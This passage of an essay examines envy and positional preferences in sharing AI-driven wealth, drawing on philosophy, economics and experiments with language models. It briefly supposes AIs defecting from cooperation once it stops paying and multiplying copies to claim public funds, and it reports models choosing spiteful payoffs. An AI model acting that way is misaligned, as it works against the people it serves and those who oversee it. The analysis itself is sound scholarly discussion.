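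In this account, envy leads people to resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else, which helps preserve the equality that cooperation depends on. AIs might develop something similar, which would amount to wanting parity. But Millidge also lists ways in which the conditions could fail. Some AIs might become far more powerful than others, or be able to calculate exactly when betrayal pays. Two AIs that each pursued a single goal, such as making paper clips or staplers, would also have less to trade than people with many interests.

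Commenters on the talk objected that cooperating for one's own benefit is different from caring about one's partners, and that a clever AI would stop cooperating as soon as it no longer benefited. Another commenter pointed out that human cooperation arose among beings of similar power, and that the way humans have treated other species is not encouraging. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce good values and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

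The objection about motives also applies to envy. Like a state, an AI might hold its rivals back to stay safe or to outrank them, and reliable protection would satisfy only the desire for safety. Competition could favour either motive, since both lead to the same behaviour while rivals are dangerous.

### Minds that copy themselves

Some claims can outgrow any payment even if nobody compares themselves with others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as hardware becomes available. If each new mind had the same right to a basic income as a human, their claims on public funds would become "effectively insatiable".

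Suppose a government fund pays $40,000 a year to each of 8 billion people, which costs $320 trillion a year. One million digital minds then become entitled to equal shares of the fund, and their number doubles every month. After 13 months they outnumber humans, and each payment has fallen to just under $20,000. After 23 months it is $38. A fund ten times as large would delay the decline by little more than three months.

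Paying according to need wouldn't protect humans either. Digital minds could be very cheap to run. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the money that keeps a human alive for a day would support a digital mind for a year.

Yet each mind in this example may want only enough to keep running and not care what the others have. If the population stopped growing, a limited sum would satisfy them all, and multiplying everyone's holdings by ten would make each of them better off. Their total claim has no limit because their number can grow without limit. By contrast, no sum can satisfy two rivals who each want to be ahead of the other, even though the number of claimants is fixed.

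| What an AI wants | Does it mind if other AIs gain? | Can all who want it have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A high score | No | Yes |
| A higher score than other attempts | Yes | No |
| To stay in use | No | Yes, while there is enough hardware |
| A larger share of the work than other versions | Yes | No |
| Enough to keep itself running | No | Yes, if copying is limited |
| As many copies of itself as possible | Only if they use resources it needs | No |

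Limits on copying can therefore solve this problem, although they would not help with rivals who want superiority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest reproductive permits, or requiring anyone who creates a new mind to first deposit enough to support it. They argue that human societies would probably adopt similar rules if people could have a baby every few minutes. A bargain that left humans 0.01% of resources would also need such a rule, or the growing population would soon have a claim on that share too.

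Copying affects relative standing when each copy gets a vote, because one group's new voters reduce every other group's share of the vote. Even a group that wanted only an equal say would have to copy itself to keep up. Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule that would prevent this by requiring anyone who makes a copy to share their existing voting power with it.

### Experiments with language models

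Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, react to unequal payoffs. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose between ways of awarding points to themselves and another model. One set of options was:

| Option | Points for itself | Points for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
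| D | −1 | −6 |

A model that wants only points takes A. Choosing B over A gives up one point to avoid being behind, which fits a wish for parity. Choosing C over B gives up another two points when the model is already ahead, so a wish for parity can't explain it, but spite or a wish for superiority could.

Each model chose once, then could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. The experiment produced 896 conversations for each set of options. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that heavily penalised the other model but also lowered its own score. Mistral Small remained cooperative, and Grok 3 Mini mostly went for its own points.

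These differences may partly reflect the prompts, which described an evaluation and told the models who was leading, and so could have suggested that the aim was to win. The numerical scores are also hard to interpret. One is meant to measure how strongly a model puts its own points first, but it rises as the model takes fewer points.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also adapted questionnaires about human envy. On one, the models' average ratings of their distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7, but the models mostly denied being envious when asked directly. The researchers acknowledge that a model may describe emotions it doesn't have.

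*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a different pattern when it used an ultimatum game to estimate the weights in Fehr and Schmidt's function for Google's Gemma model. Gemma's dislike of being ahead (about 0.542) was stronger than its dislike of being behind (about 0.454), which is nearly the opposite of wanting superiority. People usually mind being behind more. With these weights, Gemma would refuse offers below about 24% of the total, but it would choose an even split if it could divide the money however it liked.

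In other experiments, models judged how two other players had divided money. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), each model judged 60 divisions of $30. The model could accept a division and receive $10, or give up part of the $10 to take away everything the proposer had kept. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal divisions most consistently.

*Outraged AI* (2025) found that models' punishment jumped sharply between a 15:15 split and a 16:14 split, then stayed high as the splits became more unequal. People punished more as unfairness grew and less as punishment became more expensive, while the models were less sensitive to cost. The jump looks more like a strict rule against unequal splits than concern for the judge's own standing. A judge that minded having less than the proposer would have a reason to punish even splits too, since the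 proposer would have $15 and the judge $10.

Even a model's apparent belief in equality can depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide goods fairly, repeating each problem 100 times per model. In one example, two people could receive goods worth 35 to each of them, or one could receive goods worth 80 and the other goods worth 40. When the models had to devise a division themselves, they rarely chose the most equal one unless it had other advantages. When they could pick from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently preferred equality. All four models' answers also shifted when the prompt made the model one of the recipients, while human answers did not change significantly.

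Language models learn from human writing, which includes stories about envy and probably many accounts of the ultimatum game. A model that refuses a low offer may be continuing a pattern from that writing. Giving up a point or an imaginary dollar also may not be a sacrifice for a model that can't spend it. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an AI would want after much more training through competition, or with real resources at stake.

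Imitated envy could still affect a negotiation. If a model bargaining for a company turned down a good offer because people in similar stories do, the company would lose the deal whether or not the model wanted anything. A better test of the model's own preferences would give it ordinary work in which it could lower another system's score by accepting a lower score itself, with instructions that don't mention rivals or winning.

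## Whether positional preferences deserve moral weight

Suppose A and B can have 100 units each, or A can have 1,000 and B 100,000. The second option gives both of them more, but A may prefer the first because nobody would have more than she does. Agreements to share the wealth from AI could present the same choice on a much larger scale. The people drafting them would have to decide whether an objection like A's is a good reason to change the terms.

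### The case for counting the objection

The second option is a Pareto improvement, better for somebody and worse for nobody, if "better" means having more. If "better" means getting what one prefers, the second option is better for B but worse for A, and the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two options.

The economist Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, uses the version about preferences. He combines it with the assumption that people's personal and moral preferences are both consistent when they choose under risk. From this he derives that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with equal weights if everyone deserves equal treatment. He relies on preferences because he thinks that what is good for a person depends, in the end, on what that person wants. The argument for A is then short:

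- Satisfying people's preferences matters morally.
- A prefers 100 units each.
- Therefore A's preference is a moral reason in favour of 100 units each.

Other reasons may outweigh a positional preference. Suppose each person's utility is ln x − a·ln y, where x is their own holdings, y is the other person's, and a is the weight they give to position. The second option would give A ten times as much as the first and B a thousand times as much, so A prefers the first if her a is above one third. If both have a weight of 0.5, choosing the second option lowers A's utility by 1.15 and raises B's by 5.76, so their total utility still rises.

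The result changes when more people are in A's position. Suppose five people would each go from 100 units to 1,000, and they compare themselves only with B, and B only with them. Together the five lose exactly as much utility as B gains. With six, total utility is higher if everyone stays at 100. AI might make a few people enormously rich and billions of others modestly rich, so a sum that includes such objections could easily favour leaving everyone poor. This is a good reason to ask whether the sum should include those objections.

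### Excluding envy and malice

Harsanyi counts only people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. If A objects only because she wrongly believes that B took his fortune from her, her objection does not count.

He also excludes clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are true preferences. In his view, our duties to other people are based on general goodwill, and goodwill towards A can't oblige anyone to help her hurt B out of ill will. A remains a member of the moral community, but her hostile preferences don't count in deciding what is good for society.

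Deciding which preferences are antisocial is harder. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes them as a willingness to make others worse off even when this leaves oneself worse off too. By that definition A's preference is antisocial, since she would give up 900 units to keep B from having 100,000. But she may have no ill will towards him. We could test this by asking how she would feel about a third option in which both had 100,000. If she would welcome it, she wants parity, and Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice applies to her only if she would still rather keep B poor.

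Harsanyi admits that he has no general criterion for which preferences to exclude. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we have to respect only people's legitimate interests but never clearly defined them. The lack of a criterion matters most for resentment. People who resent a gap often believe that it is unjust, and if they are right, excluding their complaint along with malice would discard a good reason for changing the terms.

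The economist Ng would ignore any concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, that affects what a person prefers but not their own welfare. A's preference about the gap would then not count, but any unhappiness it caused her would. That seems a reasonable way to treat A, although it also gives some weight to a malicious person's misery at a rival's success.

### Preferences about what others get

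Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for leaving some preferences out. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that a government that owes its citizens equal consideration should ignore external preferences, because otherwise it would count some people's interests twice.

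Suppose a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre. Four residents want to swim and five want to see plays, so the theatre should win. But three others, who would use neither, admire athletes and think they deserve a pool. If their votes count, the pool wins by seven to five, and the theatregoers lose because more of the other residents favour the swimmers.

A's wish for parity doesn't fit neatly into either category. Not being below B is something she wants for herself, but whether she gets it depends on what he has. Dworkin's reason for the exclusion is that the three admirers have a view about who should benefit, and the town would be giving the swimmers extra weight because of it. A need not have any view about what B deserves, and she could reach parity by rising to his level, without his losing anything. Dworkin's argument therefore applies only weakly to parity. It applies more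 strongly to superiority, because counting A's wish to be above B means treating his lower position as a benefit.

Some personal preferences are based on external ones, which are preferences about what other people should have. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses these among the objectionable preferences that a liberal theory might "launder", or filter out. For example, a man may want to earn more than any woman at his firm because he thinks women should earn less. A dispute over AI wealth could involve similar preferences, such as a government's wish to stay richer than a country whose people it considers inferior.

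### When rival wishes cancel out

An impartial judge might not need to exclude rivals' wishes to be superior to each other, because those wishes could cancel out. If being first is worth 10 units of utility to each of two rivals, the total is 10 whoever wins. The judge could then ignore their rivalry and consider only the other effects of an agreement.

This works only if the wishes are equally strong. If being first is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, the sum is higher when A wins. The same thing happens with holdings. Let x and y be the holdings of A and B, and a and b their positional weights. The sum of their utilities is

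(1 − b)·ln x + (1 − a)·ln y.

If the weights are equal, an even split of a fixed total gives the highest sum. If A's weight is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, the sum is highest when A gets 80%. At 0.95 and 0.05, she gets 95%. The person who cares more about outdoing the other gets more for that reason alone.

Harsanyi accepts that intense desires should count for more. He gives the example of someone who risks their life to escape a government that denied them a university education. The risk shows how much the education matters to them, so he thinks society should give high priority to helping them get it. That seems right for education, but the rule is much less attractive when applied to the wish to be above others, because it would reward a ruler who was willing to risk a war for first place.

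Deleting the comparisons from the formula doesn't solve the problem either. If A gives comparisons a weight of 0.8 and B gives them 0.2, the remaining utilities are 0.2·ln x for A and 0.8·ln y for B, so A would get only 20%. She would be worse off for having cared about status, even though her need for food and shelter might be as great as B's. Anyone who excludes positional preferences therefore also has to decide how much weight to give the preferences that remain.

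Even when two people are equally competitive, their preferences may not cancel out if being behind hurts more than being ahead pleases. If being ahead adds 4 to a person's welfare and being behind subtracts 10, any inequality between the two lowers their total welfare by 6. In the pay experiment at the University of California, only staff paid below the median were upset, which suggests that people often feel this way.

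### Self-respect and excusable envy

Critics often accuse egalitarians of being envious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the best-known controversy about envy in political philosophy. John Rawls tried to show that concern about inequality can have a better basis than envy.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it, and he assumes that envy would not influence their choice. He defines envy as hostility towards other people's greater good fortune even though it takes nothing away from oneself. He distinguishes it from resentment, a moral feeling that requires a belief that somebody has acted unjustly or that institutions are unjust. One of the principles he thinks people would choose permits inequalities of income that benefit the worst off. It sets no fixed limit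 on the gap, so if only income mattered, it would favour one person having 1,000 and another 100,000 over both having 100.

But Rawls also thinks people need self-respect, by which he means a secure sense that their plans are worth carrying out and that they can carry them out. He calls envy excusable when a gap is so large that it damages a person's self-respect, in circumstances where nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. That damage is a real loss, and 900 extra units may not make up for it.

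He thinks envy is most likely to become hostile when people lack confidence in their own worth, when social life often reminds them of their position in painful and humiliating ways, and when they see no constructive way to improve it. A rapid transition to advanced AI could produce all three conditions. People might lose work they took pride in and live on payments from companies whose owners they see on the news every day, with no job that would let them catch up.

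It isn't clear how much a political agreement could do about this. *Rawlsian Self-Respect (2012)* sets out the objection that equal liberties might help citizens recognise their equal civil status but probably won't make them believe that their own aims are valuable. Rawls distinguishes equality in goods that bring prestige from equality in the respect people owe each other whatever their social position, and he considers respect fundamental. His theory therefore gives A a much stronger claim to equal rights and respect than to equal prestige.

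### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson also rejects envy as a basis for claims on others. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), she argues that "I want what you have" places no obligation on the envied person, and that offering envy as a reason is disrespectful. She also denies that caring more about something strengthens a person's claim to it. Somebody who would rather have help building a temple than enough to eat has no stronger claim to that help than to food. By the same reasoning, being intensely bothered by the gap doesn't strengthen A's claim.

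According to Anderson, people owe each other the means to live as equals. Nobody should have to live at another person's mercy, beg for a hearing or accept exclusion from public life. In her view, equality is meant to end such relationships, and how much money people have matters insofar as it affects how they relate to each other. Once everyone has enough to stand as an equal, she finds further gaps in income less troubling. How large a gap is acceptable depends partly on how easily people can turn money into social status or political influence.

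Wealth doesn't guarantee equal standing. In an essay on inequality, the SSRC, an American research council, gives the example of women who married rich men when the law placed wives under their husbands' control. They could be held in higher esteem than workers and still be powerless at home. A person with 1,000 units could be in a similar position if B's company controlled the AI systems that ran the courts, the police and the news.

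Anderson also argues that people can't sign away their basic freedoms. A contract to become a slave is void because the duty to respect a person doesn't depend on that person's consent. If she is right, an AI company couldn't legitimately buy a population's political rights with a generous income, even if everyone gladly accepted.

### When lowering the top helps the bottom

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that when the value of a good to its holder depends on how much others have, reducing what people at the top have can benefit those at the bottom in absolute terms. Narrowing the gap is then the only way to help those with less. Their argument assumes that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but it requires neither envy nor a belief that equality is good in itself.

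Suppose A and B go to court over a house, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on lawyers. If both have 100 units and spend them all, A has an even chance. If A has 1,000 and B has 100,000, and they again spend everything, her chance is about 1%, even though she is ten times richer than before. A rule that limited both to spending 100 would restore her even chance and let her keep the 900 units she had gained. Her home would be safer, although B would still be about a hundred times richer than her.

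*Priority and Position (Freiman 2014)* questions how many goods work like this. More education for everyone can create jobs, including jobs for people who remain less educated than others. If holding back the best educated opened five jobs to the less educated but kept six others from being created, it would leave the less educated worse off even in the job market. Freiman accepts that this objection doesn't apply to voting power.

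AI wealth could pay for more medical research, which would help patients however rich other people were, but it could not give every party a larger share of control over a government. The argument for reducing what the richest have is therefore strongest where people compete for control or for a court's decision, and it supports limits on spending in those contests more clearly than it supports equal wealth.

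### The levelling-down objection

Some people believe that equality is good in itself. The standard objection is that this commits them to seeing something good in making the better off worse off, even when nobody benefits. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit 1997) gives the example of blinding sighted people so that everyone is blind. Most egalitarians would agree that this would be terrible overall, because they also value people's well-being, but the objection is that it wouldn't be better in any way.

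The levelling-down objection can't show that A's preference doesn't count, because it applies only once we have another reason to think that the gap doesn't harm her. Going from the second option to the first would take 900 units from A and 99,900 from B, which seems like levelling down. But the numbers in Parfit's examples represent how well people's lives go, and he assumes that inequality isn't in itself bad for anyone. If satisfying A's preference for parity makes her life go better, moving to 100 each benefits her and isn't levelling down.

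Parfit also describes a case where nobody could have a positional preference. Half the world's people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Someone who thinks it would be better if everyone were at 145, and gives the inequality itself as the reason, believes that equality is good in itself. Envy, wounded self-respect and domination can't explain this judgement, because neither half can compare itself with the other.

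Egalitarians have several replies. Larry Temkin accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, though much worse overall. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the objection can be resisted because it relies largely on the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody, which he thinks we reject in other cases. For instance, many people think it is bad if the wicked live better than the good, even when making the wicked worse off would help nobody.

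Egalitarians can also give equality limited weight. Those Parfit calls moderates think a world with half its people at 100 and half at 200 is better than one with everyone at 100. They may still prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, although the unequal world has a higher average. Others say we should pursue equality only because treating people unequally can be unfair, so we have no reason to create equality in a way that helps nobody.

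Parfit finds the objection powerful but not decisive. He describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms. He compares this to breathing at high altitude, which is hard for people there whether or not anyone lives lower down. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) instead gives more weight to people who are worse off than others, but denies that being worse off than others is bad in itself.

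If A's life really goes better with 1,000 units, both approaches favour the second option, since both people gain. The approaches can still support a complaint about the terms. Suppose A and B could have 2,000 and 50,000 instead of 1,000 and 100,000. If utility is logarithmic and ignores comparisons, total utility is the same either way, because A's holdings double while B's halve. Any extra weight for the worse off then favours giving A 2,000. She can therefore object to a modest share because she could have had a larger one, without caring how she compares with B.

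Temkin claims in *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) that many self-described egalitarians value equality only as a means to other goals, such as reducing suffering, helping the worst off or strengthening democracy.

### What the different motives can justify

Fear of domination has the strongest claim to moral weight. A person who wants to be safe from a richer neighbour bears him no ill will, and he can satisfy her without giving up anything he is entitled to. His wish to control her deserves no weight, so it doesn't offset her wish to be safe. Her fear justifies protection from his power, but not necessarily an equal share of wealth. Most of the claim is met if courts, votes and police are secure against money, but without that security even a very large dividend may be inadequate.

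A wish for parity has a more limited claim. People owe each other equal rights and an equal voice, and a gap that makes people miserable or destroys their self-respect does real harm. But if A lives well, other people respect her, and B's fortune gives him no power over her, her bare preference for equal wealth is a weak reason to take 99,900 units from him. That preference might decide between two agreements that were otherwise about equally good.

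A wish for superiority deserves almost no moral weight, because satisfying it requires somebody else to be below. Games are an exception, since the players have agreed to a contest that somebody will lose. A state that seeks superiority because it fears attack has a claim to safety, but so does its rival. Their shared claim is to an arrangement in which neither can successfully attack the other.

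### Justified claims and effective demands

A demand is justified if others ought to meet it, and effective if the party making it can prevent or wreck an agreement that doesn't meet it. A small country without AI companies or nuclear weapons may have a strong claim to protection but no way to enforce it, while a great power may be able to block a treaty that puts it second even if it has no right to first place.

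Negotiators may have to meet an unjustified demand because the alternative is a dangerous race. This can be the right decision, but the demand is still unfair, and it matters what the other countries lose. If the great power gets a larger share of the profits, they lose some money. If it gets control over the small country, negotiators have sacrificed a justified claim to satisfy an unjustified one.

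Giving in can also encourage further demands. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 units to its members collectively, and one of them demands a mark of superior status that would leave the others 8 units worse off. If refusing has a 50% chance of wrecking the agreement, the expected loss from refusing is 50 units, much more than the loss from giving in. But Harsanyi argues that we should judge moral rules by what would happen if everybody knew about them, including how they would change people's expectations and incentives. If everyone knows that such demands succeed, more members will make them. The others would lose 48 units if six demands were granted and 56 if seven were, which is more than the expected loss from refusing.

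Parties can exaggerate how much they care about status, and leaders can encourage their citizens to care more. A developer could train an AI negotiator to reject any deal that left its owner in second place. Giving these preferences full weight would reward whoever created them. Justified claims are different. If protecting one country from attack leads ten others to ask for the same protection, the agreement becomes more expensive, but those countries are asking for something they ought to have.

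Demands for superiority can also become impossible to meet when more than one person makes them. Freiman tells how the soprano Maria Callas insisted that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its next highest-paid singer. An opera house could easily afford that for one star, but if a second singer insisted on the same clause, it could not satisfy both.

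## Terms that could meet positional preferences

An agreement to share AI wealth can't give each party more than all the others. It can give them equal shares, keep the present ratio between their wealth, or let them take turns in a leading role. Which of these terms works depends on which comparison the parties care about.

### Equal shares

The simplest term gives every party the same amount. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a pie that appears from nowhere, so that nobody has a special claim to it and everyone must agree on how to divide it. Leaving aside threats and holdouts, he thinks people would find equal shares the obvious solution. If equal division made the pie smaller, they might accept an unequal division that made the smallest share larger. He doesn't think this model fits things that people have produced, and AI companies would probably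 say the same about their profits.

Equal shares satisfy parties that want parity, provided they agree on whether it should hold between governments or between citizens. The two conflict for China and the United States because China has about four times as many people. If the two governments received equal amounts, there would be about four times as much per American as per Chinese citizen. If every person received the same amount, China would get about 80% of the total.

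Equality also has to be renewed over time. If two parties start level and one earns 10% a year on its investments while the other earns 5%, the first will have 2.5 times as much as the second after 20 years. A party that wants superiority, or that is ahead today and fears losing its position, would refuse equal shares from the start.

### Fixed ratios

A fixed-ratio clause multiplies everybody's holdings by the same factor, so nobody's relative position changes. Bostrom and colleagues propose a looser version, which they call continuity. They want institutions to stay stable enough during the transition to advanced AI for parties to make deals before they know who will win. They also want the transition to avoid unnecessarily large changes in inequality and in people's rank. In their view, anyone who objects to such changes on moral grounds, or expects to lose from them, has reason to want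 continuity.

Owners can't easily protect their rank by spreading their investments. Some assets, such as stakes in secretive start-ups, are hard to buy, and values may change faster than investors can react. Even a perfectly diversified investor could lose first place to a lucky gambler. Suppose 1,000 people with $1 million each bet it all on separate gambles with a 1% chance of a hundredfold gain. About ten will end up with $100 million, enough to overtake somebody who started with $5 million and whose wealth grew tenfold with the economy.

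People who are now behind have less to fear from such upheavals. Suppose one person has 910 units and nine have 10 each. If all ten swapped fortunes at random, each would get 100 units on average, and none of the nine could end up worse off. A fixed ratio takes away their chance of getting the 910 units. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want smaller gaps, not a few poor people changing places with the rich.

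Fixed ratios would also preserve the effects of past injustice. A country that is poor because another one plundered it would stay behind by the same ratio. Its people might find this harder to bear after the transition, because capital is easier to pass on than talent, and owners who lived much longer could keep it.

### Two powers at 55 and 45

Suppose power A holds 55 units and power B holds 45, and an agreement would raise the total from 100 to 10,000. The table shows three ways to divide the new total.

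| Term | A gets | B gets | What happens to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | 5,000 | 5,000 | It disappears |
| Equal shares of the growth | 5,005 | 4,995 | The gap stays at 10 units, and the ratio falls from 1.22 to 1.002 |
| Fixed ratio | 5,500 | 4,500 | The gap grows to 1,000 units, and the ratio stays at 1.22 |

If both powers fear falling behind their present relative positions, A needs at least 55% of the growth and B at least 45%, so they can agree only on keeping the present ratio of 55 to 45. If A cares only about ranking first, equal shares of the growth would satisfy A and bring B very close to parity. A negotiator should therefore find out whether A wants to protect its rank or its ratio before conceding 500 units.

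The powers have more room to agree if they will trade some relative position for growth. Suppose each has logarithmic utility and gives comparisons half as much weight as its own holdings, and both keep their current holdings if there is no agreement. A would then accept any share above about 8%, and B any share above about 6%.

If B insists on leading, it needs more than 50%. A still needs at least 55%, so the two demands add up to more than 105% of any total. Unless A is willing to come second, no division can satisfy both, and the powers would have to compare themselves on something else.

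### Caps on the largest holdings

A cap bars any party from holding more than a set share of wealth, votes or computing power. It mainly addresses the fear of domination. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways advanced AI could concentrate power. For example, income could shift from wages to capital, which people own much less equally, and automated surveillance could let a regime rule without public support.

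A lower cap gives more protection. If decisions need a majority and no party may hold more than 30% of the votes, two parties can still take control together. A 20% cap raises the minimum to three parties, and a 10% cap raises it to six. The cap also has to be a share of the total. A limit of $100 billion on any fortune would be 0.1% of a $100 trillion economy, but only 0.0001% after the economy grew a thousandfold.

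Caps largely fail to satisfy a party that wants parity, since a party with 1% would still be far below one with 20%. A party that wants superiority could keep its lead but not extend it past the cap. An AI company or a state that expects to exceed the cap is the most likely to refuse it, especially if it has linear preferences. Such a party would find a cap on votes or weapons easier to accept than one on wealth, and a cap of that kind might protect the others just as well.

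### A tax on status spending

Robert Frank wants to make competition for position more expensive. His reasoning resembles an argument for arms control. Suppose two families want the last place at a good school. The place is worth $60,000 to each family and goes to whichever has the more expensive house. A bigger house costs an extra $40,000 and provides $20,000 worth of extra comfort. If their houses cost the same, each family has an even chance of getting the place.

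| | The other family stays put | The other family buys bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Your family stays put | $30,000 | $0 |
| Your family buys bigger | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The entries show what your family gains. Buying the bigger house is better for each family whatever the other does, so both buy and each gains $10,000. If neither had bought, each would have gained $30,000. As Commonweal explains, refusing to upgrade is smart if everybody does it but foolish if only you do. Any tax above $10,000 on the bigger house would keep both families where they are, so neither would pay it.

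Frank (2007) argued in *Falling Behind*, his testimony to the US Congress, that such competition spreads down the income ladder. When the richest people build bigger houses, those just below them change their idea of what is normal, then those below them, and so on. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median family's real income rose by less than 15%. Frank attributes this to practical concerns rather than envy. Families who buy cheaper houses often get worse schools, and people who share the road with 7,500-pound vehicles have a reason to buy a heavier car.

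Under Frank's proposal, people would pay tax on their income minus their savings and a large allowance, at rates that rise with spending. The Mises Institute, which opposes the idea, reports an example in which the rate on the last dollar reaches 100% at $1 million of yearly spending and 200% at $4 million. Frank says high rates on consumption encourage saving, while high rates on income discourage it, according to NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Research Scholar Robert Frank argues in favor of a consumption tax* (2015).

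Higher taxes are supposed to hurt the rich little because their rivals face the same increase. Cato Institute's *Robert Frank's Strange Case for Taxing the Rich*, also critical, gives the example of a million people with incomes above $500,000 whose taxes rise from 30% to 40% of income. They all have less to spend, but their ranking stays the same. This would console them only if they compared themselves with each other. An American who wants a bigger yacht than a foreign rival would fall behind unless the rival's taxes rose too.

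The tax doesn't always reduce what people pay to compete. The rivals with logarithmic utility who each spent a fifth of their wealth on rank would still pay a fifth after a 100% tax, but half of that would go to the government, which could spend it on something useful. The contest would use up half as many real resources.

A tax of this kind suits people who want to keep up with their neighbours at lower cost. It does nothing to prevent domination and could make it worse, because it exempts savings, and a large fortune gives its owner power even if he lives modestly. It also cannot restrain states, because they have no common tax authority.

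### Separate communities

People could also compare themselves with somebody else. Nozick describes a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 out of 150 basketball shots, while everyone else sinks one. He thinks he is very good until the professional Jerry West arrives. Nozick adds that people find success far away easier to ignore than the success of a former workmate who now owns the factory. Communities with their own customs and little contact with AI billionaires might therefore be content with modest shares.

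Dividing 1,000 people into ten communities creates ten first places instead of one, but also ten last places. Members may also start to compare the communities. Ghiglino and Langtry cite evidence that people buy more status goods when other social groups get richer. In their model, people spend more to make up for their group's loss of standing. Groups that face discrimination spend more for the same reason. Communities that people choose freely might avoid some of this, but a community reserved for people AI had made redundant probably would not.

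People who want recognition from the whole world would refuse to live this way. The term also would not help a state that fears attack, because ignoring a rival doesn't make it less dangerous.

### Many kinds of distinction

People in the same community can measure themselves by different standards. Nozick thinks self-esteem rests on what sets a person apart. Hardly anyone in a rich country feels proud of being able to read or vote, though people did when few could. Nozick quotes Leon Trotsky's prediction that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. He replies that people at that level would find it unremarkable, because everyone they knew would have reached it too. Wealth could likewise become unremarkable if AI made everyone rich.

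Making people equal in one respect may also lead them to compare themselves in others. Nozick argues that if a society equalised wealth, people might judge each other by looks, intelligence or athletic skill instead, and each difference would hurt more as fewer remained. The best way to avoid large differences in self-esteem is for people to disagree about what matters, so that they can give the most weight to what they do well, as long as some others value it too.

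If people are ranked by ten unrelated standards, about 65% are in the top tenth on at least one, compared with 10% if there is only one standard. With 30 standards, about 96% are. Real advantages often go together, so the true figures would be lower. Econlib's *Envy* also suggests that people presumably resent lacking other gifts as bitterly as lacking money.

Nozick doubts that a government could arrange such variety, because if a campaign against one standard succeeded, people would judge themselves by how much they had contributed to the campaign. Vlad Tarko is more hopeful about markets. His paper *Polycentric status contests* (2026), on how suppliers respond when positional goods become more expensive, predicts that markets tend to break the worst status contests into competing hierarchies and turn the most damaging ones into more useful contests for prestige. He argues that governments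 often protect a single hierarchy instead. His prediction about markets comes from a model, and it would be less reassuring if a few AI companies controlled those markets.

How much a competition for status benefits other people depends on what the competitors do to win it. Henderson points out in *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing* that others gain knowledge when scientists compete for prestige, but little when climbers compete to reach the highest peaks.

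Different parties will not keep leading in different respects if money can buy every distinction. *A Social-Status Rationale for Repugnant and Protected Market Transactions* (Harless and Pancs, 2018) models people who lose status when somebody else has more of every good than they do. Rules against trading some goods for others can protect them. Suppose A has 90 units of wealth and four seats on a council, and B has 10 units and six seats. B leads in seats, but if seats were for sale, A might buy three of them and lead in both. An agreement could therefore forbid the sale of seats and honours, although a poor party that would rather have the money might object.

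If A and B both insist on leading, an agreement could let each lead in a different area. Suppose A values being first in wealth at 7 and first in science at 3, and B values them the other way round. If each leads in the area it values more, each gets 7, while a coin toss for both leads would give each an average of 5. But if both care almost entirely about military strength, leading in science won't compensate either of them for being second militarily.

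### Taking turns

Rivals can take turns holding an honour that they can't divide. This suits parties that want to be seen in first place, since each gets there eventually, and parties that want parity over the whole cycle. It won't satisfy a party that is unwilling to come second even for a year.

Short turns are fairer than long ones. Suppose two powers alternate forever and value each year 10% less than the one before. Whoever goes first gets 53% of the total value with one-year turns and 89% with 20-year turns. A coin toss can decide who starts. The honour should also carry little power, because a president who commands an army may not leave when the term ends.

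### How many ranks to offer

An agreement may create ranks, such as titles for donors or classes of membership in an international body. Xiao's model of selling status, in which ties count half, can help decide how many ranks to create. Under a standard condition on how much buyers value status, a seller maximizes revenue by giving each paying buyer a separate rank and excluding those who care least about status.

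Xiao proves, though, that a seller can earn at least half of the maximum revenue with a single rank. A seller of status can't earn more than one who could give every buyer the top position, because only one person can really be at the top. Everyone who buys a single rank gets at least half of the top status, so they will pay at least half as much as they would for the top position. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a single rank brings in 92% of the maximum revenue.

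Buyers' interests are different. Suppose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, status also runs from 0 to 1, and a person's benefit is their valuation times their status, minus what they pay. The table follows from Xiao's formulas under these assumptions.

| Arrangement | Average benefit | Compared with one free rank |
|---|---|---|
| One free rank for everyone | 0.25 | |
| Separate ranks, and the seller keeps the money | 0.17 | Nobody gains and nearly everyone loses |
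| Separate ranks, and everyone gets an equal rebate | 0.33 | Everyone gains |

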